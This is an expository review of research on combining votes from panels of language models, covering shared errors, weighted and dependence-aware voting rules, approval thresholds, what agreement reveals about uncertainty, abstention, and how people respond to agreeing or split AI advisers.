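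Chen tested the effect of format with graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, none of the 130 questions was answered wrongly by all 52 models. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. On the 79 questions with a complete set of answers, all 18 models were wrong on ten, or 12.7%. Part of the increase may come from using fewer models, since a smaller panel is more likely to all be wrong. Five models judged the written answers, and the rate also depends on how their verdicts are combined. It falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 24.1% if all five must approve. The rate is above zero in each case, so the near absence of shared failure in the multiple-choice version is at least partly an effect of the format.

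Another objection is that the models are out of date. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, from 2024, and many of the models that Kim and colleagues studied are older. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports how newer models classified 483 financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 wrong, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. The error correlation was about 0.75, higher than for any pair in Kohli's panel. Yet all 44 models in the study were wrong together on only two passages, which again shows that one can infer little about a whole panel from the correlation between two models. Some of the shared errors may be due to ambiguous passages, and one test can't establish a trend, but this one gives no sign that newer models are more independent.

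### A test that could settle the dispute

The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the studies so far. In a better one, individual experts would answer the same questions as the models, so that researchers could calculate the correlation between real people's errors. The answer key would have to come from something other than the experts' majority answer, such as later events, experiments or computer-checked proofs. The questions should be new, so that no model has seen the answers, and should require written answers rather than a choice between options.

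Each model should answer each question several times, so that researchers can separate the errors it always makes from those it makes only on some attempts. Researchers should publish each model's answer to each question, because averages over pairs of models cannot show how often every model on the panel was wrong together. They should also choose the best single model on one set of questions and compare it with the panel on another, so that luck does not inflate that model's score.

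Such a study is feasible. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items, which a paid expert could manage. Measuring an all-wrong rate of about 5% to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 questions, but only the models would need to answer them all. If equally accurate experts had error correlations close to 0.4, a panel of models would be about as independent as the human panels that people already trust. If the experts' correlations were nearer 0.1, nine models would be a much poorer substitute for nine experts than you would expect from their individual scores.

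## Whether a better voting rule can make up for shared errors

A majority vote gives every member the same weight, regardless of how accurate it is or how often it repeats another member's mistakes. Researchers have proposed many rules that use more information about the members to try to recover some of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Most of these rules require either a set of questions with known answers or a large number of questions without known answers.

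### Weights from accuracy

Suppose three independent members answer a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. A plain majority is right with probability 0.792, so the panel does worse than its best member. The standard remedy is to weight each vote by the log-odds of the member's accuracy p:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best member's weight is ln 9, or about 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The two weaker members together cannot outvote the best one, so the panel follows it and is right with probability 0.9.

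The rule uses logarithms because each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. A member with 90% accuracy is nine times as likely to vote for the right answer as for the wrong one, so its vote multiplies the odds by nine. A vote from a 60% member multiplies them by 1.5. It therefore takes six 60% members in agreement to outvote the 90% member, since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4.

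As Li and Hai note, Nitzan and Paroush gave the optimal weights for independent jurors in 1982. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend them to questions with K options, under the name Optimal Weight:

w = ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

With four options, three members that are each right 60% of the time can outvote one that is right 90% of the time if they agree, because independent members seldom pick the same wrong option. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule using the same votes and accuracies is right more often, provided the members' errors are independent. They also shuffle the options for each question, which spreads each member's mistakes evenly over the labels A to D but cannot stop several members from choosing the same tempting wrong answer.

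If all members are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a plain majority is optimal. Kohli's nine judges were almost equally accurate on MNLI, scoring between 64.4% and 71.8%. At those accuracies, the five weakest judges would still outvote the four strongest under log-odds weights, and the weights could only have broken the 11 ties among the 1,000 items. Kohli weighted the votes by accuracy rather than log-odds, which raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%.

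When members do differ in accuracy, shared errors can make the weights harmful. Suppose a panel has one member that is right 90% of the time and six copies of a single member that is right 60% of the time. The weights count the copies' votes as six separate pieces of evidence, so the copies always outvote the better member and the panel is right only 60% of the time.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

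In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate members' error rates from the votes alone. The method starts with a guess at the correct answer to each question, such as the majority's answer. It treats these guesses as correct and counts how often each member gives each answer when a particular answer is right. It then uses these error rates to reweight the votes and produce new guesses, repeating the process until the estimates settle.

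This can work because how often members agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose three independent members are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of yes-or-no questions. The first two agree on 74% of questions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. No other set of better-than-chance accuracies produces those three figures, so we can calculate each member's accuracy from the votes alone.

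Now suppose the panel has one 90% member and two copies of a 60% member. The copies always agree. Two independent members who are better than chance could always agree only if both were always right, so the method estimates the copies' accuracy at 100%. The 90% member agrees with them on 58% of questions, so the method estimates its accuracy at 58%. The method therefore always chooses the copies' answer, which is right 60% of the time, and gives it a probability of 100%.

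Real panels are less extreme. The Dawid-Skene method raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI. One likely reason for the loss is that the judges all tended to answer "contradiction" too often, and without an answer key the method cannot distinguish a shared tendency from the truth. Wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine judges missed, although contradiction was the right answer on only 16.5% of all items.

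### Inverse Surprising Popularity

Ai and colleagues propose another rule that requires no answer key. They adapt "surprising popularity", which Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced for human crowds in 2017. That rule picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than the members' own answers would lead one to predict. Ai and colleagues argue that it suits crowds with a systematic bias, and that it does worse than a majority vote when the members are mostly right. Their own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, reverses the prediction:

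1. Over many questions, record how often each member chooses each option when another member chooses a given option.
2. On a new question, take each member's vote and look up how the others would be expected to vote if that member had chosen a different option.
3. Average these expectations to get an expected number of votes for each option.
4. Choose the option whose actual votes exceed the expected number by the most.

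In one of their examples, two members are always right and two guess at random between two options. Both guessers are wrong on a quarter of the questions, which ties the vote, so majority voting with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight. In a tie, the expected counts under the inverse rule are 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one. Each actually gets two, so the right answer has more votes than expected and the rule is correct every time.

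With two options, the formula reduces to a vote that weights each member by its average rate of agreement with the others. In the example, the reliable members have a weight of 0.67 and the guessers 0.5. This makes sense if errors are independent, because accurate members then agree with the rest more often. But two members who share mistakes also agree more often, which raises their weights, so the rule has the same weakness as the Dawid-Skene method.

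The theoretical guarantee is also limited. Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average surplus is at least as large under their rule as under majority voting, which doesn't guarantee that their rule is right more often. In a simulation with independent members who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority voting scored 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%. Optimal Weight, using the true accuracies, scored 91.4%. At these accuracies, neither the inverse rule nor Optimal Weight overturns a three-to-one vote, so their whole gain comes from ties, which majority voting settles at random.

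Ai and colleagues then tested panels of four language models on three datasets. UltraFeedback asks which of two replies is better, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, and the task is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health. To apply Optimal Weight without an answer key, they estimated the models' accuracies from how often the models agreed, or from how often each model matched the inverse rule's answers. Both estimates gave the same results for a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4:

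| Accuracy (%) | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Other panels mixed stronger and weaker models. Across all 16 panels and three datasets, Optimal Weight with accuracies estimated from agreement beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases. The gains are small for the strong panel, but the method runs in seconds on a laptop, according to the conference summary of *Beyond Majority Voting*. Part of the gain may again come from ties, which a panel of three or five would not have on two-option questions.

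Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) object in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that these rules assume members vote independently once the right answer is fixed. Ai and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension where questions vary in difficulty and members in ability. Harder questions bring every member closer to chance, so members can fail together. The best weights depend only on ability. But members do no worse than chance on any question in this extension, so it leaves out questions with a tempting wrong answer, which cause the most trouble for a vote.

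### Modelling the shared errors

Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence directly, with a formula that physicists developed to describe magnets. For a yes-or-no question, their most general rule computes

score = b + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ bⱼₖvⱼvₖ

and answers yes if the score is at least zero. Here vⱼ is 1 if member j votes yes and 0 otherwise, and aⱼ is the weight of that vote. The last sum runs over pairs of members. If members j and k are especially likely to say yes together when the right answer is no, bⱼₖ is negative and their joint vote counts for less. If the pattern of agreement is the same whatever the right answer, the pair terms disappear and the rule becomes a weighted vote whose weights already allow for the dependence.

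Terms for pairs of judges can capture information that weights for individual judges miss. Suppose several judges always agree with each other about toxic comments but call them toxic only half the time, and vote at random on harmless ones. Every judge is right half the time, so all the log-odds weights are zero. Yet with enough judges, checking whether they all agree reveals which comments are toxic. Real judges are unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that the effective number of votes does not measure all the information in a pattern of agreement. It is also a counterexample to Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent perspective from about 2.2 effective votes.

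Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their rules with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. The researchers fitted the rules to the judges' votes without using an answer key.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain majority | Weighted majority | One pattern of dependence | Separate patterns for yes and no |
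|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

Gains of seven or eight points over a weighted majority are large for rules that use the same votes, and they are the best evidence that modelling shared errors can help. For six judges, the most general rule has to estimate 42 numbers, compared with 12 if the judges were independent, and the researchers gave it 1,000 to 3,000 items to learn from. Their main comparison is with other voting rules, so it doesn't show whether a user would have done better by relying on the best judge.

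### Adding a model that reads the question

The rules so far use only the votes. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) adds a small language model, GPT-2, that reads each item and estimates the probability of each answer. The method also gives each judge two skill numbers, which are estimates of how often it votes yes when the correct answer is yes and no when the correct answer is no. Training adjusts GPT-2 and the skill numbers together to predict the judges' verdicts as well as possible, with a penalty that limits the influence of overconfident judges. The method then combines GPT-2's estimate with the verdicts using Bayes' theorem, treating the judges as independent.

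Sun and colleagues tested it on spotting invented content in dialogue (HaluEval), recognising truthful answers (TruthfulQA) and predicting which of two replies people preferred (Chatbot Arena). The table gives results for the version in which a judge's skill can vary from item to item. Small judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and large ones about 70 billion.

| Accuracy (%) | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
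|---|---|---|---|
| Small judges, majority | 76.2 | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| Small judges, Dawid-Skene | 76.8 | 67.8 | 64.7 |
| Small judges, SkillAggregation | 81.1 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Large judges, majority | 80.8 | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| Large judges, Dawid-Skene | 80.9 | 84.1 | 70.6 |
| Large judges, SkillAggregation | 84.8 | 84.6 | 70.7 |

The method makes large gains only on HaluEval, and much of that improvement comes from GPT-2. When Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 just to imitate the majority of the small judges, it scored 78.8%, more than half the way from 76.2% to 81.1%. The method reads the items themselves, which gives it information that the votes lack, so it can in principle overrule even a unanimous panel. Training it requires no answer key, although they chose its settings with 250 labelled examples. With only 1,000 items to learn from, it did not reliably beat majority voting.

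On Chatbot Arena, correcting a known bias in the judges helped more than any of these rules. Some small judges consistently preferred whichever reply came first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the judgements raised the accuracy of majority voting from 63.9% to 66.3%, but required twice as many judgements. The advantage of the Dawid-Skene method over majority voting then fell from 0.8 points to 0.1, so much of its earlier gain probably came from compensating for this bias. Sun and colleagues list correlated errors among the judges as a problem for future work.

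### Choosing the members

Another approach is to keep the voting rule and choose a panel whose members share fewer errors. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that if members err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. They handle correlated errors by choosing members using mutual information, which measures how much a set of votes reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new information. Estimating mutual information requires questions with known answers.

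The tests covered 12 models on medical questions (MedMCQA) and 13 on MMLU, with each question turned into statements to accept or reject. On the medical questions, a panel of the five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 16.3% for a panel of five chosen by mutual information. The first four models chosen by accuracy were all from OpenAI, while selection by mutual information started with GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1 and then added models from three other developers. On MMLU, panels of four had error rates of 15.0% when chosen by accuracy and 14.4% when chosen by mutual information.

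GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on about 16.9% of the medical questions, and GPT-4.1 alone on about 15.0% of the MMLU ones. Compared with these single models, adding the next most accurate models gained almost nothing, while careful selection lowered the error rate by about 0.6 points in each case. Diversity alone was a poor guide for choosing models. A method that looked for accurate models but penalised similar answers soon added GPT-4.1-nano, which answered only 67% of the medical questions correctly, and the method's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

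Turkmen and colleagues combined the votes by looking up which answer had most often been right for each pattern of votes. This accounts for every kind of dependence, but 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had 8,000 labelled statements to learn from. Many patterns were rare or missing, and the error rate with all 13 models rose to about 17.1%, higher than GPT-4.1's alone.

### Ranked ballots

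Members can also rank the options instead of naming one. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems in which language models work together and found that most left the decision to one model or counted first choices. They then compared several election rules. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

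Each panel consisted of ten runs of the same model. On MMLU, a single GPT-4 ballot chosen at random was right 75.6% of the time. Counting first choices raised this to 82.5%, and each of these three ranked rules raised it to 81.9%. For most models, the rules differed by less than a point. Ranking sometimes helped weaker models on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions. For GPT-3.5, the Borda count scored 28.5% there, compared with 26.5% for counting first choices. Rankings were also better at ruling out the worst options.

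Zhao and colleagues did not test panels of different models, so their results provide little evidence about errors shared between models. Rankings can help if members who choose the wrong answer usually put the right one second, but not if all members rank the same wrong answer first, because each of these election rules then selects that answer.

### Changing the number of votes required

So far every mistake has counted equally. In practice, approving a faulty program may do far more harm than rejecting a sound one, and a panel can allow for this by requiring more approvals. Li and Hai measured how much it helps to choose the number of approvals required well, and how much more it helps to account for shared errors.

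They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, running 20 of them locally and reaching the other eight through online services. The models had to approve or reject 400 factual claims, 400 solutions to mathematics problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers had planted an arithmetic mistake in half the solutions and a bug in 157 of the programs. Each model judged every item four times. Li and Hai measured a panel's performance by its loss:

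loss = share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items approved

Here κ combines how common bad items are with how harmful it is to approve one. Suppose five independent members each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and κ is 4. A majority vote rejects 5.8% of good items and approves 10.4% of bad ones, for a loss of 0.47. Requiring four approvals rejects 26.3% of good items but approves only 1.6% of bad ones, and the loss falls to 0.33.

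Shared errors change this calculation because they make strict thresholds less effective. Five independent members would all approve a bad item about 0.1% of the time, but five identical members would do so 25% of the time. Li and Hai therefore estimated how strongly each pair of models erred together, separately for good and bad items. They chose thresholds on half the items and tested them on the other half, with panels of three to nine members and five values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

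| Way of choosing the threshold | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest predicted loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest predicted loss, allowing for shared errors | 50.77 |

Taking the costs into account reduced the loss by 7.75 units (95% confidence interval 6.34 to 8.86), and modelling shared errors reduced it by another 1.73 (0.68 to 2.33). About 82% of the total improvement came from the costs and 18% from the shared errors, although the two methods gave different thresholds in 41% of cases. Modelling shared errors also made the predicted losses much more accurate, explaining 97% of the variation in actual losses, compared with 84% when errors were assumed to be independent.

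The total reduction was 19.9% for panels that included different models but only 2.0% for panels made of three runs of one model. Repeated runs gave nearly identical votes, so changing the number of approvals required made little difference.

A threshold also cannot use all the information in the votes. Suppose nine members each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and they share errors much more on bad items than on good ones. A good item then rarely gets all nine votes, but if one member approves a bad item, the rest may well approve it too. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence of quality than eight approvals out of nine. A threshold cannot take this into account, because any threshold that accepts eight approvals also accepts nine.

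### Why the reported gains differ so much

Kohli found that standard reweighting closed at most 11% of the panel's shortfall, while Li and Hai reduced loss by 15.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most of Li and Hai's reduction came from aiming for lower loss instead of higher accuracy. In the five-member example, requiring four approvals cuts the loss by 31%, but if half the items are good, it also lowers accuracy from 92% to 86%. Kohli measured accuracy, so this kind of change would have counted as a failure.

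The two studies also use different baselines. Kohli's 11% is the share of the gap to a hypothetical panel with independent errors that the Dawid-Skene method closed on AlphaNLI. The method raised accuracy there by 0.8 points, which removed about 7% of the panel's errors. In Li and Hai's experiment, modelling shared errors cut the remaining loss by about 3%. Both results suggest that a better rule helps, but not much.

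The gains that Balasubramanian and colleagues report are harder to reconcile with these results. On the relevance task, their rule made 44% fewer errors than a weighted majority. The tasks may differ, or the pair terms may capture something that thresholds and single weights miss. Kohli tried weights based on the correlations between judges, but still gave each judge a single weight, without pair terms. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two replies, these weights closed 20.6% of the shortfall, or about 1.4 points, but on AlphaNLI they did worse than majority voting. Applying the pair rule to Kohli's votes, and comparing it with the best single judge, would show whether the large gains carry over.

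No rule that picks among the members' answers can exceed the ceiling that Chen described, because sometimes no member gives the right answer. Below that ceiling, how much a better rule can help depends largely on whether the shared errors follow a learnable pattern. The tendency to see contradictions on MNLI is such a pattern, and a few hundred labelled items might be enough to show how far to discount a verdict of contradiction. If the shared mistakes are scattered and have no pattern to correct, the panel needs outside evidence.

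## What agreement and dissent reveal about uncertainty

A patient who shows a scan to 14 diagnostic programs gets 14 verdicts and usually can't check any of them. If eight programs report cancer and six report no cancer, the patient needs to know how much to trust the majority. A vote selects an answer, and the split also indicates how likely that answer is to be right.

### What a lead is worth

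Suppose fourteen programs split eight to six between two answers that were equally likely beforehand. Each program is right 70% of the time, and the programs err independently. The probability of this split is proportional to 0.7⁸ × 0.3⁶ if the majority is right and to 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁸ if the minority is right. The odds in favour of the majority are therefore (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.845 that the majority is right. These odds depend only on the majority's lead of two votes, because the other six votes on each side cancel.

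Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula. If each member has accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, a majority with a lead of d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

The probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin, whatever the size of the panel. If each system is independently right with probability 0.7, the majority has a 0.845 chance of being right after a vote of 2–0, 8–6 or 51–49. Before the vote, a panel of 14 has a 0.938 chance of reaching the correct answer, with ties broken at random, so a user is right to become less confident on seeing an 8–6 split.

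The starting odds matter too. If only 1% of such scans show cancer, an 8–6 vote for cancer raises the probability to about 5%. With programs of this accuracy, it takes a lead of six votes to make cancer more likely than not.

Most people would trust a 51–49 vote less than a 2–0 vote, and in practice they are probably right. The formula assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose that 14 independent members are each right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. A close vote then suggests that the question is hard, and after an 8–6 split the majority is right only 52% of the time. Anyone who knows only the panel's average accuracy will trust narrow majorities too much.

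### Why good panels disagree

Sasahara and colleagues also calculate how often a user will see a divided panel. They call a panel visibly split when at least two members are on each side, because a single mistake is enough to explain a lone dissenter. For K independent members, the probability of a visible split is

1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

A panel splits visibly when at least two members are right and at least two are wrong. The chance that at most one member is right and the chance that at most one is wrong both shrink towards zero as the panel grows, so a large panel almost always splits unless its members are perfect. Twenty independent members who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, but they split visibly on 61% of questions.

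If the members' accuracy is below 0.8, a visible split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 6 members at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. In a large panel, each extra member multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, the members' accuracy, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4pq), where q is 1 − p. The two factors are equal when p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 0.8. At 0.7 they are 0.70 and 0.92, so the chance of near-unanimity falls faster than the chance of a wrong majority.

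This crossover has little practical meaning by itself, because a panel can split and still be right. A panel of 14 members, each with an accuracy of 0.7, does both on 89% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues propose the crossover as a reference point for experiments on how to show people divided advice, not as a reason to stop adding members.

A panel that seldom splits may be sharing errors, because independent members who make mistakes should disagree. Fourteen independent members with an accuracy of 0.7 should split visibly on 95% of questions. In simulations where the members' hidden scores had a correlation of 0.5, they split visibly on only 63%. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million for independent members.

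But easy questions can also make splits rare. The panel whose members are each right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the rest splits on only 73% of all the questions, although its members share no errors beyond those that difficulty explains. Distinguishing shared errors from easy questions requires knowing how hard the questions are, which usually takes an answer key. The frequency of splits also can't show whether a panel is mostly wrong, because members who are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as members who are right 70% of the time.

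### When unanimity is suspicious

Agreement can even count against an answer. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and for those the test is positive 90% of the time, wherever the workshop was. After five positive results in a row, the probability that the pot is British reaches 95%. Further positive results lower it towards 50%, because a long unbroken run is more likely for a pot with the added element than for one without it.

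The same numbers can describe a panel of 14 models answering a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Each model is normally right 70% of the time. On 1% of questions, something misleading in the wording makes each model answer yes with probability 0.9, whatever the truth. If the right answer is yes, the probability of 14 yes votes is

0.99 × 0.7¹⁴ + 0.01 × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.0090

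If the right answer is no, it is

0.99 × 0.3¹⁴ + 0.01 × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.0023

The unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.0090 / (0.0090 + 0.0023), or about 0.80. The table repeats the calculation for other votes.

| Votes for yes and no | Probability that yes is right, errors always independent | Probability that yes is right, 1% chance of misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8–6 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
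| 10–4 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| 12–2 | 0.9998 | 0.978 |
| 13–1 | 0.99996 | 0.925 |
| 14–0 | 0.99999 | 0.797 |

A unanimous vote is weaker evidence here than an 8–6 split. The effect depends on how surprising the agreement is. If each model were normally right 95% of the time, 14 yes votes would be unsurprising, and the answer would be right with probability 0.995. Gunn and colleagues also point out that if the tests stay slightly informative even on contaminated pots, enough results will push confidence back up.

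They apply the same reasoning to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with witnesses. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They also suggest that it supports a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that sentencing must wait a day in case new points emerge for the defence.

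### How much agreement means in language models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether it is right. Participants in a graduate computer science course, 53 in all, put each question to models of the GPT-4.1 family 50 times. On GPQA, the graduate science test that Liu also used, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts in 77% of cases. Those answers were wrong 48% of the time. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with 28% of high-agreement answers wrong.

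Some of this agreement depended on the position of an answer rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer across orders only 56% of the time. Different models also shared confident mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance.

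These error rates are probably higher than current models would show in normal use. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the science questions right, surprisingly low for such a strong model, and Ding notes that some questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled. Agreement was still useful for saving money, because stopping as soon as a consensus appeared cut the number of attempts by 60% without increasing the error rate.

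### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring how often models share errors normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They study how often two models accept the same false claim. By the formula given earlier, this rate depends on both the models' accuracy and their error correlation. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the first model makes every error the second makes.

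Their test uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on their rate of shared error.

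The test misses mistakes that are logically consistent. If both models accept that 61 is greater than 72 and deny that it is less, their answers don't contradict each other and look the same as correct verdicts on another pair. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those both also accept the true claim. The test then shows that the shared error rate is at least 6%, when it is actually 10%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the verdicts alone without assumptions about which claims are true.

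The researchers read each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from its internal activity. The test caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. But many models answered "yes" too readily, which produces contradictions, and after a correction for this the test caught 30% to 78%. For the internal readings, which had been trained on both claims in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. A system that has learned to be consistent seldom contradicts itself, so the test works worst on the systems people would most like to use. It also requires someone to write the pairs properly, because the guarantee fails if both claims in a pair are true.

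Even so, agreement can hide many errors. On three datasets of passages and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes too often. Without an answer key, the test could prove that 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual statements, fewer than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false.

Choosing models from different families did very little to reduce shared errors. The models that were alone in their family were less accurate than average, which could have hidden a benefit. But when Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families still lowered the rate of shared error by no more than about one percentage point. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing who built the two models.

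The models' own uncertainty predicted errors better. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain model's internal reading was to the borderline. Of the tenth closest to the borderline, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims.

### Letting unsure members abstain

A plain vote ignores this kind of uncertainty. Members could instead report probabilities for an opinion pool, or abstain when they are unsure. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for members who can abstain. Each member has a fixed accuracy that nobody knows at the start. The member answers practice questions, learns whether each answer was right, and uses this record to calculate the probability that its accuracy is above one half. It votes on the final question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. If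 every accuracy was equally likely at the start, a member with three right answers and two wrong ones calculates a probability of 0.66, so it would vote with a threshold of 0.5 and abstain with a threshold of 0.75.

Karge proves that the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows if members err independently, their average accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount, and competent members' chance of voting never falls below some fixed minimum.

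In Karge's simulations, half the members are right 75% of the time and half only 35%, and each answers 19 practice questions. With a threshold of 0.5, a member votes only if it got at least ten right. About 99% of the stronger members and about 9% of the weaker ones pass. In a panel of 50, the majority is then right about 99% of the time, compared with about 73% if everyone votes. Karge also derives a guaranteed minimum for the majority's accuracy at any given panel size, but it is very cautious, at only 17% for this panel.

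The benefit depends on members judging themselves correctly. Karge also simulated panels whose strong members were pessimistic at first and whose weak members were confident. These panels still did better than panels in which everyone voted, because feedback on the practice questions corrected the false impressions. Without feedback, it could happen that only the 25 weak members voted, and their majority would be right about 6% of the time. Too much caution also does harm, since with a threshold of 0.999 only 11% of the strong members would vote, leaving about three voters in a panel of 50.

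For language models, the theorem has a more basic limitation. A member's confidence depends on its overall record, not on the particular question. Models with good records will therefore all vote on a misleading question, a case that the assumption of independent errors rules out. Karge suggests using the method to reduce false statements by groups of language models but has not yet tested it on any. The practice questions could also supply the log-odds weights described earlier. With those weights, even members who are right 35% of the time would be useful, because their votes would be counted in reverse.

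A model could instead abstain when its confidence in an answer is low, but the available measures of confidence only weakly predict whether the answer is right. Ding compared three of them for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 of the science questions. Being right had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement between repeated answers, 0.21 with the confidence the model stated, and 0.19 with the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, the differences between these correlations may be due to chance.

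### How people respond to AI panels

Most of these calculations are invisible to users, who see only whether the advisers agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how 348 online workers in Japan responded to such advice. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. For each case, they gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple classifiers, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

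Without advice, participants were right about 64% of the time. On the income task, they were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the typical participant scored 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Participants would have scored 70% by always copying a single adviser, so those who received advice on the dating task generally did worse than that.

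The table shows how often participants switched to the advisers' answer, or to the majority's, after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | One adviser | Five advisers, 5–0 | Five advisers, 4–1 | Five advisers, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Unanimous panels influenced participants the most, and a single dissenter clearly reduced that influence on the reoffending and dating tasks. Participants also became more confident after unanimous advice. After a 3–2 split, they became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks, and their accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

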